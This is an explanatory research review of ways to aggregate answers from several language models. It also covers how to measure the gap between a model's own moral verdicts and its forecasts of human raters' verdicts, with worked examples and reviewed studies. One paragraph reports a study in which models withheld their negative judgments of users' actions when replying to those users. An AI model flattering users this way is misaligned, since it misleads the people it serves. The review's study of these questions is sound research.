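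Ai and colleagues illustrate this with four models, two of which are always right while the other two guess. Suppose the accurate models answer yes and the guessers answer no, so a majority vote is tied. Because the accurate models always agree, the ordinary rule predicts 2.33 votes for yes. Yes gets only 2, so the rule wrongly picks no. The inverse rule predicts 1.67 votes for yes, fewer than the actual 2, so it picks yes.

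With two possible answers, both rules amount to weighted votes. For each pair of models, let $c$ be 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, and in general twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If $\bar{c}_j$ is the average of $c$ between model $j$ and the others, its vote has the weight

$$w_j = 1 - \bar{c}_j \quad \text{(ordinary rule)}, \qquad w_j = 1 + \bar{c}_j \quad \text{(inverse rule)}.$$

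In the example, $\bar{c}$ is one third for the good models and zero for the guessers. The ordinary rule gives a good model two thirds of a vote and a guesser one vote, while the inverse rule gives a good model one and a third votes.

The ordinary rule therefore discounts models that usually agree with the others, and the inverse rule favours them. Favouring them makes sense if the models err independently and each does better than guessing, because the more accurate models will then agree with the others more often.

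Ai and colleagues also use the results to estimate accuracy. They treat the inverse rule's answers as if they were correct, count how often each model matches them, and give the more accurate models more weight. (A second way of estimating accuracy, directly from the rates of agreement, gave nearly the same results.) With four models from different families, including GPT-4o, the percentages correct were:

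| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Inverse rule | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The UltraFeedback task is to choose the better of two replies, and MMLU contains four-option exam questions. The ARMMAN task was to predict which women would drop out of the non-profit's telephone programme on maternal health. The inverse rule's gains over majority voting are small but fairly consistent. It did better in 96 per cent of comparisons across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on the three datasets.

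It helped much less with shared mistakes. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17 per cent of these right, and the inverse rule got 19 per cent. Weighting by estimated accuracy got 25 per cent, the same as random guessing among four options would.

### Why the results are compatible

The three studies give little support to the ordinary surprisingly popular rule for crowds of models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain, Shuo Liu found a small loss, and Ai and colleagues' proof favours majority voting when each model does at least as well as guessing and the models' errors on a given question are independent. The inverse rule's success doesn't contradict these findings, because only one of the three studies tested it.

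The inverse rule helps by identifying the better models, which it can't do when all 25 answers come from one model. It also needs models that do better than chance, as they did on Ai and colleagues' datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, most answers were wrong, so a model that often agreed with the others would often have shared their mistakes. The rule uses counts of past answers, so its success isn't evidence that a model's own forecasts contain useful information.

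### Agreement about rats

None of these experiments tested moral questions. UltraFeedback comes closest, since its answer key records which reply an evaluator preferred. But a higher score on it only means that the method better predicts that evaluator's preferences.

Suppose we ask five models whether killing rats with traps is wrong. Three say "not wrong" and two say "wrong". The three have agreed with one another on every earlier moral case, while all other pairs of models have agreed on 75 per cent of those cases.

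| | Weight of each of the three | Weight of each of the two | Total for "not wrong" | Total for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Inverse rule | 1.75 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 3 |

The ordinary rule picks "wrong" and the inverse rule picks "not wrong". The inverse rule is right to give the three models more weight if they agree because each is good at judging moral cases. The ordinary rule is right to discount them if they agree because their developers hired similar raters, since their votes are then closer to one vote counted three times. The votes and the rates of agreement are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which rule is right.

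For a question about a state capital, researchers could check past answers to learn which explanation is right. For the question about the rats, they would need evidence beyond the votes. They could find out whether the three developers used the same raters, or retrain one of the models on judgments from different people and see whether its verdict is still "not wrong".

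## Asking a model for its verdict and its forecast separately

To study the gap between a model's own moral verdict and its forecast of human raters' verdicts, researchers need both answers on the same case, with neither influencing the other. The most relevant published studies only partly do this. One asks moral questions but has models predict people's actions instead of their verdicts, and another has models predict what people think but mostly leaves out ethics.

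### Four questions about one act

Four questions that sound alike can have four different answers. Here is a possible wording of each for the case of the rats:

| What the researcher wants to know | Wording | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| What is right | "Is it wrong to kill rats with traps?" | Own verdict |
| What the model would do | "You find rats in your kitchen. Do you set traps?" | Stated choice |
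| What people do | "What percentage of US adults with rats in the kitchen set traps?" | Forecast of behaviour |
| What people judge right | "We asked 500 US adults whether it is wrong to kill rats with traps. What percentage said it is wrong?" | Rater forecast |

A person can think that trapping rats is wrong, set traps anyway, know that the neighbours do too, and expect most of them to see nothing wrong with it. In general, behaviour is a poor guide to moral verdicts. For example, hardly anyone gives a kidney to a stranger, but nearly everyone would praise someone who did.

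Only the last question gives a rater forecast, because training rewards a model for matching raters' judgments, not their conduct. A rater who would never turn in his own brother may still prefer the reply that recommends calling the police, and a mirror learns to predict that preference.

The question about what the model itself would do is the hardest to interpret. A chatbot can't physically be in the situation, so its answer may describe what it would advise, what an imagined person would do, or what it thinks a good assistant should say.

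### The whistleblower study

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, asked six models about people who witness a crime and know the culprit. They varied the severity of the crime over four levels and the relationship over another four (stranger, acquaintance, friend and family). The mildest fraud pads a travel expense by $20 and the worst pads a departmental budget by $20,000. For each of the 16 combinations they wrote 27 prompts, using three types of crime, three versions of the scenario and three descriptions of the relationship. Each prompt ended with one of three questions:

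- "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- "Do people report it in that situation?"
- "Do you report it in that situation?"

That makes 1,296 prompts, 432 for each question. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B, most of them released in 2025.

For each combination, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of answers in favour of reporting. In every model, the median share was above 0.9 when the question was what is right. When the question was what people do, the average was around 0.5, and the shares varied much more with the crime and the relationship. For example, according to o3-mini's answers, it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but loyalty keeps people from doing so. The models' own decisions were close to their judgments of what is right, also averaging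 above 0.9.

This shows that models can give clearly different answers about what is right and what people do, but not that a model's own verdict differs from its forecast of human verdicts. Suppose 95 per cent of raters say it is right to report a best friend's burglary, but only 40 per cent of people would do it. A model that perfectly mirrored its raters would call reporting right and predict that most people wouldn't do it. Those two answers would differ even though the model had no view beyond its raters' own, and its forecast of the raters' verdicts would match its own verdict.

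The wording of the prompts may partly explain why the models' decisions resemble their judgments of what is right. In the prompts, "someone" witnesses the crime and the culprit is "their" best friend. A model asked "Do you report it?" may put itself in the witness's place, or it may answer as an outsider, who has no friend to betray and so has little reason to keep quiet. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to this question only 82 per cent of the time, compared with over 99 per cent for the other two questions. Kim and colleagues attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but it would be odd for these to affect one question so much more than the others.

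They also looked for moral vocabulary in the models' reasons. Words about loyalty were more common when models predicted behaviour, and words about care were generally more common when they judged or decided. The required format put the answer before the reason, so the models may have used these words to justify an answer they had already given. Kim and colleagues don't claim that considerations of loyalty or care drive the decision.

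To check the models' predictions of human behaviour, four annotators judged whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported, so the check compared predictions of behaviour with verdicts. All four annotators agreed on 61 per cent of the cases. The models ranked the cases much as the annotators did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, but the average error was large, at about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the main text gives 0.23). The high correlation probably means that both sets of answers depend on how serious the crime is and how close the culprit is. The article describes the annotators in one place as hired and in another as members of the research team, so they may not have been independent.

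Kim and colleagues acknowledge that without data on what people do in these scenarios, they can't say how accurate the predictions are. Their prompts name no population, allow only yes or no, and cover a single dilemma in which most people would expect the answer "report". They report three runs of every prompt in the main text but describe a single run in the appendix, so it isn't clear how much the answers would change on repetition.

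The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. In a follow-up with four versions of OLMo, an open model, one version's forecast of how often people report (0.75) was higher than its judgment that reporting is right (0.58). Two others predicted very little reporting (0.13 and 0.11), and their own decisions (0.61 and 0.53) were well below their judgments of what is right (0.77 and 0.84). The versions differ in size and in the last stages of training, so those stages may affect how much a model's answers to the three questions differ.

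An earlier workshop version, *Mind the Gap*, used other wordings: "Would you report it?", "Do you think I would report it?", "Would people in that position report it?" and "Would you advise them to report it?" Again the models chose reporting more often when answering for themselves than when predicting what people would do, so the difference doesn't depend on a single phrase. Asking for advice probably comes closer to getting a verdict than asking a chatbot what it would do, but none of these questions is about what people would judge right.

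### A study that asks whether others would agree

The other study, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), used 4,407 statements rated by 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States. Each person answered two questions about each statement they saw: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most people would agree with this statement?"

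Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 models, from very small ones to GPT-5, the same two questions and told them to start each answer with yes or no. They asked each question in its own chat session because earlier text in a conversation can change a model's answer in unexpected ways. Where possible, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". Otherwise, they repeated the question between 23 and 50 times.

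These are the right two questions to ask, because a model gives its own verdict when it says whether it agrees with a moral statement and forecasts human verdicts when it predicts whether other people would agree. The models gave different answers to the two questions about 10 per cent of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 12 of the 21 people who rated it did.

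A few of the statements on which models most often answered the two questions differently were moral or political. Fourteen of the 35 models did so for a statement about supporting abortion and a woman's right to choose, and 15 did so for "Live your life as though your every act were to become a universal law", a version of one of Immanuel Kant's principles. But 15 models also did so for a statement about whether a bag from a fast food shop will be full of food, and 15 for one about whether "we should sign up for the mailing list". These last differences seem unlikely to reflect independent judgment. To interpret the 10 per cent, we would need to know how often the same models give different answers to two wordings of the *same* question.

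Yes-or-no answers also don't show how far a model's verdict is from its forecast. A model that is sure a statement is right should answer yes to both questions whether it expects 55 or 99 per cent of people to agree. The probabilities of those answers don't show the distance either. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 95 per cent to agreeing with "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 40 per cent to the answer that most people would agree. The 40 per cent measures the model's uncertainty about whether a majority agrees, not the share of people it expects to agree. In fact, 86 per cent of people agreed.

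### A protocol for measuring the gap

A better design would use the moral cases from the whistleblower study and take the separate sessions and the question about other people's views from the common sense study.

1. Name the raters. "Most people" could mean humanity, Americans or people who write online. "500 US adults from an online panel, surveyed in 2025" is specific enough for someone to check. If the aim is to detect a mirror, the group should resemble the people whose judgments trained the model, although companies often don't disclose who they were.
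2. Use the same case, scale and language for both questions. The model rates an act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), then in another conversation forecasts what percentage of the raters chose each number. The language matters because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' moral judgments align well with human ones in some languages and poorly in others.
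3. Start a new conversation for every question, with any memory feature switched off.
4. Keep other people's opinions out of the verdict prompt, and keep out anyone with a stake in the answer.
5. Write several paraphrases of each question, and draw several answers to each paraphrase.
6. Run everything with step-by-step reasoning on and again with it off, where the model allows this.
7. On a subset of cases, ask both questions in one conversation, half the time with the verdict first and half the time with the forecast first. This part measures how much the answers influence each other and doesn't count towards the gap.

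The verdict question must be worded carefully. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used a scale from −10 (very morally wrong) to 10 (very morally virtuous) and introduced it with "In this survey, you will be asked to rate the morality of specific actions." That suited the study's purpose, but a model could take the word "survey" as a cue to answer like a typical participant. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) asked for a "private" argument followed by a score from 1 to 7 that matches the model's opinion. This comes closer to asking for the model's own verdict, but because the model always argues first, the score can't show what it would have said without the argument.

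Leaving interested parties out matters because models soften their verdicts for them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Models that judged a user's actions wrong in an independent evaluation often didn't say so when they replied to that user. If the verdict prompt reads "I killed the rats in my shed", part of the gap between the model's verdict and its forecast may come from politeness towards the user.

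Suppose the model gives the trapping of rats a 2 and makes this forecast:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast share of raters | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The mean forecast is 4.4, so the gap is $2 - 4.4 = -2.4$ points, or 40 per cent of the distance between the ends of the scale. Reporting the full forecast as well is useful because a mean can mislead when raters are divided. If half of them choose 1 and half choose 7, the mean is 4, and a model that copied any one rater would show a gap of 3 points. In the table, the model's forecast puts 15 per cent of raters at 2 or lower, so its own verdict of 2 is unusual but not isolated.

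### How one answer contaminates the other

When both questions are in one conversation, the first answer is part of the model's input for the second. If the model has just called an act wrong, it may raise its forecast of how many people agree, either to keep its answers consistent or because it treats its own verdict as evidence. A forecast that most raters approve may likewise move its later verdict towards theirs. A contrast effect is also possible, since a model may treat a second, similar question as a hint that the answer should differ.

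Let $v$ be the verdict and $f$ the mean forecast from separate conversations. If the forecast comes second and moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the verdict, it becomes

$$f' = f + \lambda (v - f), \qquad \text{so the gap is} \qquad v - f' = (1-\lambda)(v - f).$$

With the figures above and $\lambda = 0.5$, the forecast drops from 4.4 to 3.2 and the gap shrinks from −2.4 to −1.2. A contrast effect makes $\lambda$ negative and widens the gap. Asking for the forecast first gives the corresponding fraction for the verdict. The two fractions can differ, since a model might adjust its forecast after giving a verdict but not adjust its verdict after giving a forecast.

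Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ by measuring how much $f' - f$ rises with $v - f$ across many cases. They should use a different sample of $f$ in each difference. If both used the same sample and it happened to be too low, both differences would be too high, and $\lambda$ would look positive even when the answers don't influence each other.

Using separate conversations only prevents one answer from influencing the other through the conversation's text. A model that mirrors human opinion can still do so in a fresh session. With reasoning on, a model may also write "most people would find this acceptable" before giving its own verdict, or work out what is right before giving its forecast. Where developers make the reasoning visible, researchers can count how often this happens and check whether the gap between verdict and forecast is smaller in those answers. Researchers can't always turn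 reasoning off, though. With GPT-5, Nguyen and colleagues could only tell the model to leave its reasoning out of the answer.

### Is the gap the same the second time?

To test whether a gap persists when the questions are reworded, researchers can split the paraphrases into two sets and measure the gap on every case with each set, in new conversations and preferably on different days. The correlation between the two measurements across cases is the gap's test-retest reliability.

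This reliability can be poor even when both answers are very stable. Suppose verdicts and forecasts vary equally from case to case, with variance $\sigma^2$, and correlate with each other at $c$. The gaps then have a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-c)$. If $r$ is the average reliability of the two answers, and their random errors are independent, $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ of that variance is error. The reliability of the gap is therefore

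$$r_{\text{gap}} = 1 - \frac{1-r}{1-c} = \frac{r-c}{1-c}.$$

Even if the verdict and the forecast each have a reliability of 0.95, the gap between them has a reliability of only 0.5 when they correlate at 0.90. The two answers share most of their stable variation, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared part but keeps the errors of both. They are likely to correlate strongly because a model and its raters will both judge torture to be worse than queue-jumping.

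Averaging $k$ independent measurements raises the gap's reliability from $r_{\text{gap}}$ to $k r_{\text{gap}} / (1 + (k-1) r_{\text{gap}})$, so four measurements raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8, and nine raise it to 0.9. The measurements have to use different wordings, because if one phrase makes a model harsher, 100 samples with that phrase will repeat the same error, and the gap will look more reliable than it is. Researchers can measure how much of the reliability depends on phrasing by calculating it first with identical wordings, then with new ones, and taking the difference.

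If every gap is one point larger in the second measurement, the correlation between the two measurements is still perfect, so researchers should also report the average change. They should record the exact version of the model too, since companies update the models behind their products. Even a perfectly reliable gap may come from a habit of answering, such as a preference for "no" or for the first option on a list.

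### Does the separation exist inside the model?

A model's verdict and forecast can differ even if both come from the same information inside the model. Researchers can investigate this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. In the simplest case, the probe finds a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activations that is higher for true statements than for false ones.

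An early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), used stories about false beliefs. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and doesn't see a coworker replace it with almond milk. In Mistral-7B, a small model, many components carried information about what was really in the pitcher. Most carried none about what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers predicted her belief with over 80 per cent accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the model's activations along a direction they had found for reality and the character's belief combined, its accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while shifting them in a random direction had no effect.

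In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. Then they copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another to see which parts changed the answer. One part holds a colour, whether it is the one Anna believes or the real one. Replacing it changed answers about reality and answers about Anna's belief roughly equally. Another part, active where the question appears, selects whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. They found this in three families of models with about 7 billion parameters, while models with 3 billion couldn't reliably work out what a character believed.

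The models can therefore distinguish what someone believes from what is true. But the prompt supplied both colours, whereas for a moral question the model has to produce both the right answer and the raters' answer from what it learned in training. The experiments show how a model might switch between two answers, but they don't show that it has two different moral answers. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small set of sentence templates, and they take no position on whether these states count as beliefs.

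Forecasting raters' verdicts is more like reporting a popular error than like reporting Anna's mistake about a cup. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote false statements that people of a past era accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. They then had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin. The model played the characters convincingly, but its scores on a truth probe barely changed. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training the model on examples of a character's answers raised the score for the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more intensive kind of character training raised the score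 by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62 per cent, so more intensive training can change more than what a model says.

The direction that separated what an era believed from what it rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for truth. So this model represents what people believed at the time largely separately from what is true, at least for historical facts. If the same held for ethics, a model could have a moral verdict that isn't a by-product of its forecast of human verdicts.

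There are good reasons to doubt that truth probes measure truth. Sturgeon and colleagues note that theirs may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. After they trained a model on a character's answers, the probe gave the false beliefs of the character's era a score of 0.43, but only 0.05 of that came from the training. This fits their concern, since statements that people once found credible apparently get an intermediate score before any role-play begins. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that such probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that they pick up the model's own belief, which can be wrong. If so, they would suit the study of a model's own verdicts, but the evidence again comes from factual answers.

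*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that most probes classify every statement as true or false, which leaves no category for contested claims. It adds that a probe's score isn't necessarily a degree of belief. Both points apply to ethics, where many interesting cases are contested and the size of the gap between a model's verdict and its forecast matters.

Training a probe requires labels, and moral labels come from people. When everyone agrees on a case, "this is wrong" and "people call this wrong" get the same label, so a probe could learn either one. Christiano and colleagues described the same difficulty for their reporter, though here it concerns the model's activations rather than its answers. Methods that need no labels don't avoid this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the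 methods available then found whatever feature was most prominent, whether or not it was knowledge. They expected it to remain hard to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A mirror in effect simulates one such character, its average rater.

Post-training seems to leave a model's direction for factual truth largely intact, according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). A direction for moral verdicts might be equally stable, or it might shift towards the raters' views. Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after training on moral labels from a group whose views are known and unusual.

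Researchers could also adapt the design with the historical characters. A past society approved of some acts that a model now calls wrong, such as duelling, and condemned others, such as poisoning a guest. Because the model's own verdict is the same for both kinds of act, a direction that separates them would represent that society's approval. If this direction were at right angles to the one for the model's own verdicts, the model would represent its verdict separately from its forecast for that society. The verdict could still be a forecast for present-day raters. Testing that requires many cases where the model's verdict differs from its forecast for those raters, and researchers can find such cases only if they can measure the difference reliably.

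## How accurately models forecast human moral judgments

A reliable gap between a model's own verdict and its forecast of human verdicts can still come from a forecasting error. If a model consistently underestimates how many people condemn killing rats with traps, its verdict will differ from its forecast by about the same amount however the question is worded. To find out how much of the gap is forecasting error, researchers also need the share of raters who actually call the act wrong.

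### Splitting the gap

Let $v$ be the model's own verdict, expressed as the probability it puts on "wrong". Let $f$ be its forecast of the share of raters who say "wrong", and $h$ the actual share. Then

$$v - f = (v - h) + (h - f).$$

The term $v - h$ is the model's disagreement with its raters, and $h - f$ is its forecast error. In the earlier example, a model put 0.90 on "wrong" and forecast that 60 per cent of the raters would agree, a gap of 0.30. If a poll finds that 88 per cent of the raters say "wrong", 0.28 of the gap is forecast error and only 0.02 is disagreement. The same gap can also have the opposite make-up, and a gap of zero can hide a large disagreement:

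| Own verdict | Forecast | Actual share | Gap | Disagreement | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

A model that only mirrors human judgments could easily produce the top row. Training on raters' labels may have taught it to call acts wrong about as often as the raters do, while its forecast draws on what people write about public opinion. If newspapers keep complaining that nobody cares about rats, its forecast of how many people object to harming them will be too low. Its own verdict will then predict human judgments better than its forecast does.

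Researchers therefore have to poll the raters, and polls have sampling error. If the true share is 88 per cent, a poll of 500 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a poll of 25 people about 6.5. Polling every case would be expensive, so researchers might poll a sample of cases, measure the model's average forecast error and subtract it from the gaps in the unpolled cases. This correction works only if the model makes similar errors on similar cases.

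### Everyday norms, and an unequal contest

The most striking claim for models' forecasts comes from etiquette. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had ratings from 555 people in the United States, each of whom judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked four models to estimate the average rating, five times per scenario, and compared each model's distance from the true average with each participant's:

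| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat, with its answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are fairer, because participants could only give whole numbers. (The paper's abstract gives the unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 and rounded ones for the rest, which exaggerates GPT-4.5's lead.)

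The models forecast the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings and nobody asked them to predict what others would say. If half of a panel rates talking on the phone on a bus a 3 and the other half rates it a 7, the average is 5 and every member is off by 2, even those who know exactly how the panel divides. A model that forecasts 6 is off by 1, so it is closer to the average than any member of the panel.

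Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard, not stating their own taste. That is plausible for belching at a family dinner but much less so for moral questions, where a vegetarian can condemn eating meat while knowing that most people don't condemn it. The percentages in the table therefore don't show that models forecast better than people do.

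The average errors are still useful because they measure forecast error directly. GPT-5's average error is 9 per cent of the length of the scale. The model in the earlier example rated trapping rats 2.4 points below its forecast, a gap of 40 per cent of the scale, which is far more than an error of ordinary size could explain. But some errors are much larger than average. GPT-4.5 forecast 2.73 for reading in church, but people's average was 6.43, an error of 41 per cent of the scale. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction.

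### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made the comparison fairer by asking 320 people to estimate the averages for the same 555 scenarios, as the models had. Six models clearly outperformed the average person, which is a weaker claim than outperforming everyone. People often gave extreme answers, as if they were still being asked whether the behaviour was right or wrong.

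Individual people made large errors, but each person made different ones, so averaging many people's estimates made them much more accurate. The models made smaller but systematic errors that recurred across runs and across models, so averaging several models helped little. The best estimates came from combining people's estimates with the models'.

In the earlier study, forecast errors correlated between pairs of models at 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.5. For example, all four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there. A little of this correlation comes from errors in the human averages, which shift every model's measured error in the same direction. The averages have a typical standard error of 0.32, which probably adds only about 0.1 to each correlation.

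If $k$ forecasters have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair's errors correlate at $\rho$, the error of their average has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation between models' errors is $\rho = 0.5$, averaging four models reduces the typical error by 21 per cent, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 29 per cent. If people's errors were independent, averaging 25 people's answers would reduce the typical error by 80 per cent.

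Finding the same gap between verdict and forecast in several models is weak evidence that the models disagree with people. If five models all condemn an act more strongly than they predict the raters will, they may be responding to the same moral consideration, or their forecasts may all be wrong in the same way. Adding people's forecasts would make the estimate of the raters' verdicts more accurate, but researchers who have recruited people to forecast verdicts could just as easily ask them for their own verdicts.

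### Forecasts of moral ratings

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected moral ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people, a sample representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. The scale ran from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Four models, including GPT-5, rated the same scenarios and separately estimated what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings.

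Dillion and colleagues studied how well models can reproduce human ratings, using data that include model verdicts, model forecasts and actual human ratings for the same cases. The decomposition requires no other data, so it would be easy to extend their work by subtracting each model's forecast from its own verdict.

Their comparison of averages uses the models' own ratings, so it measures disagreement, not forecast error. GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's averages at 0.97 but typically differed from them by about one point, while two halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points on average. GPT-5 wasn't harsher or kinder than people overall. Most likely it rated bad acts as worse and good acts as better than people did on average, as GPT-4o-mini did with the elevator door and the wrongfully convicted prisoners. A single verdict can be more extreme than an average over people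 who disagree, which tends towards the middle of the scale.

When a model's verdicts follow people's averages this closely, there is little disagreement between them to detect. If GPT-5's own verdict on one of these scenarios differed by three points from its forecast of the human average, the first explanation to suspect would be an error in the forecast.

Asking GPT-5 and the other models to forecast the full spread of people's ratings usually worked better than asking for their own rating 500 times and treating the answers as a sample of people. The advantage depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it directly stated the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did badly at this and gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. It did better when it estimated only an average and a standard deviation. A poor forecast may therefore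 reflect the format of the question as much as the model's knowledge of people.

Dillion and colleagues also asked two models to forecast average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. The forecasts correlated with the actual national averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. These correlations are much lower than GPT-5's 0.97 on the moral scenarios, but both models are older than GPT-5, and the tests differ in difficulty. The moral scenarios range from cruelty to heroism, so a model can get a high correlation just by telling the two apart. The survey averages are closer together, and the differences between countries are subtler.

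### Cases that divide people

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They removed the forum's typical phrasing, then asked ten models whether the behaviour was acceptable, once for each human comment on the dilemma (about 32 times on average). For each dilemma, they compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people.

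Of the individual models, the GPT models came closest to human judgments, with an average difference of 0.25. A mixture of all the models reduced the difference to 0.22. The models agreed with people when nearly everyone gave the same judgment, but when people were about evenly divided, the difference rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the mixture.

Despite the name, the 0.25 is the size of the disagreement term, $v - h$, not the gap between verdict and forecast. Russo and colleagues sampled the models' own verdicts and never asked them what share of people would find the behaviour acceptable. Some prompts told the model to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender, but that yields an imitation of one person. A model could disagree with the forum this much and still forecast its votes perfectly.

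Much of the wider gap between models' and people's answers on divisive cases follows from arithmetic. If a model calls an act wrong every time, its share of "wrong" answers differs from the human share by 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agree and by 0.40 when 60 per cent do, although it sides with the majority in both cases. If people split evenly, a model that gives the same answer 84 per cent of the time would differ by 0.34. Chance also adds more to the gap when people are divided. Two samples of 32 answers from the same population differ by about 0.10 on average when it is evenly split, compared with about 0.04 when it splits 95 to 5.

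A decisive model will show the largest gaps between its own verdicts and its forecasts on the most contested questions, even if its forecasts are perfect. For example, a model that calls killing rats wrong and correctly forecasts that 52 per cent of people will agree has a gap of 0.48 (1 minus 0.52), even though its opinion is common. Researchers should compare a gap with those from equally divisive cases before treating its size as a sign of unusual judgment.

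Dillion and colleagues found a similar pattern with ratings. Across 204 scenarios, including those of Schröder and colleagues, when the standard deviation of people's ratings was one point higher, a model's rating was about one point further from people's average. Their results also allow a more charitable reading of GPT-4o-mini's answer about the elderly mosquito. People found the reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. Models did worse on the rewordings by 1.08 points, but after adjusting for confusion and disagreement, the difference was 0.44 points and no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still be partly at fault, since questions that divide people may also be harder for models.

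Both studies measure how far models' verdicts, rather than their forecasts, depart from people's answers as disagreement grows. Forecasts needn't get worse in the same way, because a model can correctly forecast that people will be evenly divided. Models can partly predict which cases divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated with the actual figures at 0.53, so researchers could use such estimates to decide which cases to poll first. Its stated confidence is less useful for this. It was higher where GPT-5's forecasts of the full spread of ratings were better, but had no relation to how far GPT-5's own rating was from people's average.

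### Which way the errors lean

Random forecast errors mostly cancel out over many cases, but a consistent bias remains and can make a model look stricter or more lenient than its raters when it is neither.

The direction of models' errors seems to depend on whose judgments they forecast. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models, which included GPT-4o, had to predict how the average person in each country would answer a questionnaire about values such as care, loyalty and purity (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). They overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The pattern persisted when the researchers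 used local languages.

Misjudging a population's values would distort the gap between a model's own verdicts and its forecasts. If a model underestimates how much Nigerians care about purity, it will probably also underestimate how many Nigerian raters will condemn a degrading act. It will then appear stricter than those raters even if it condemns the act exactly as often as they do. If it overestimates how much Americans care about a value, it would appear more lenient than American raters whose verdicts it matches.

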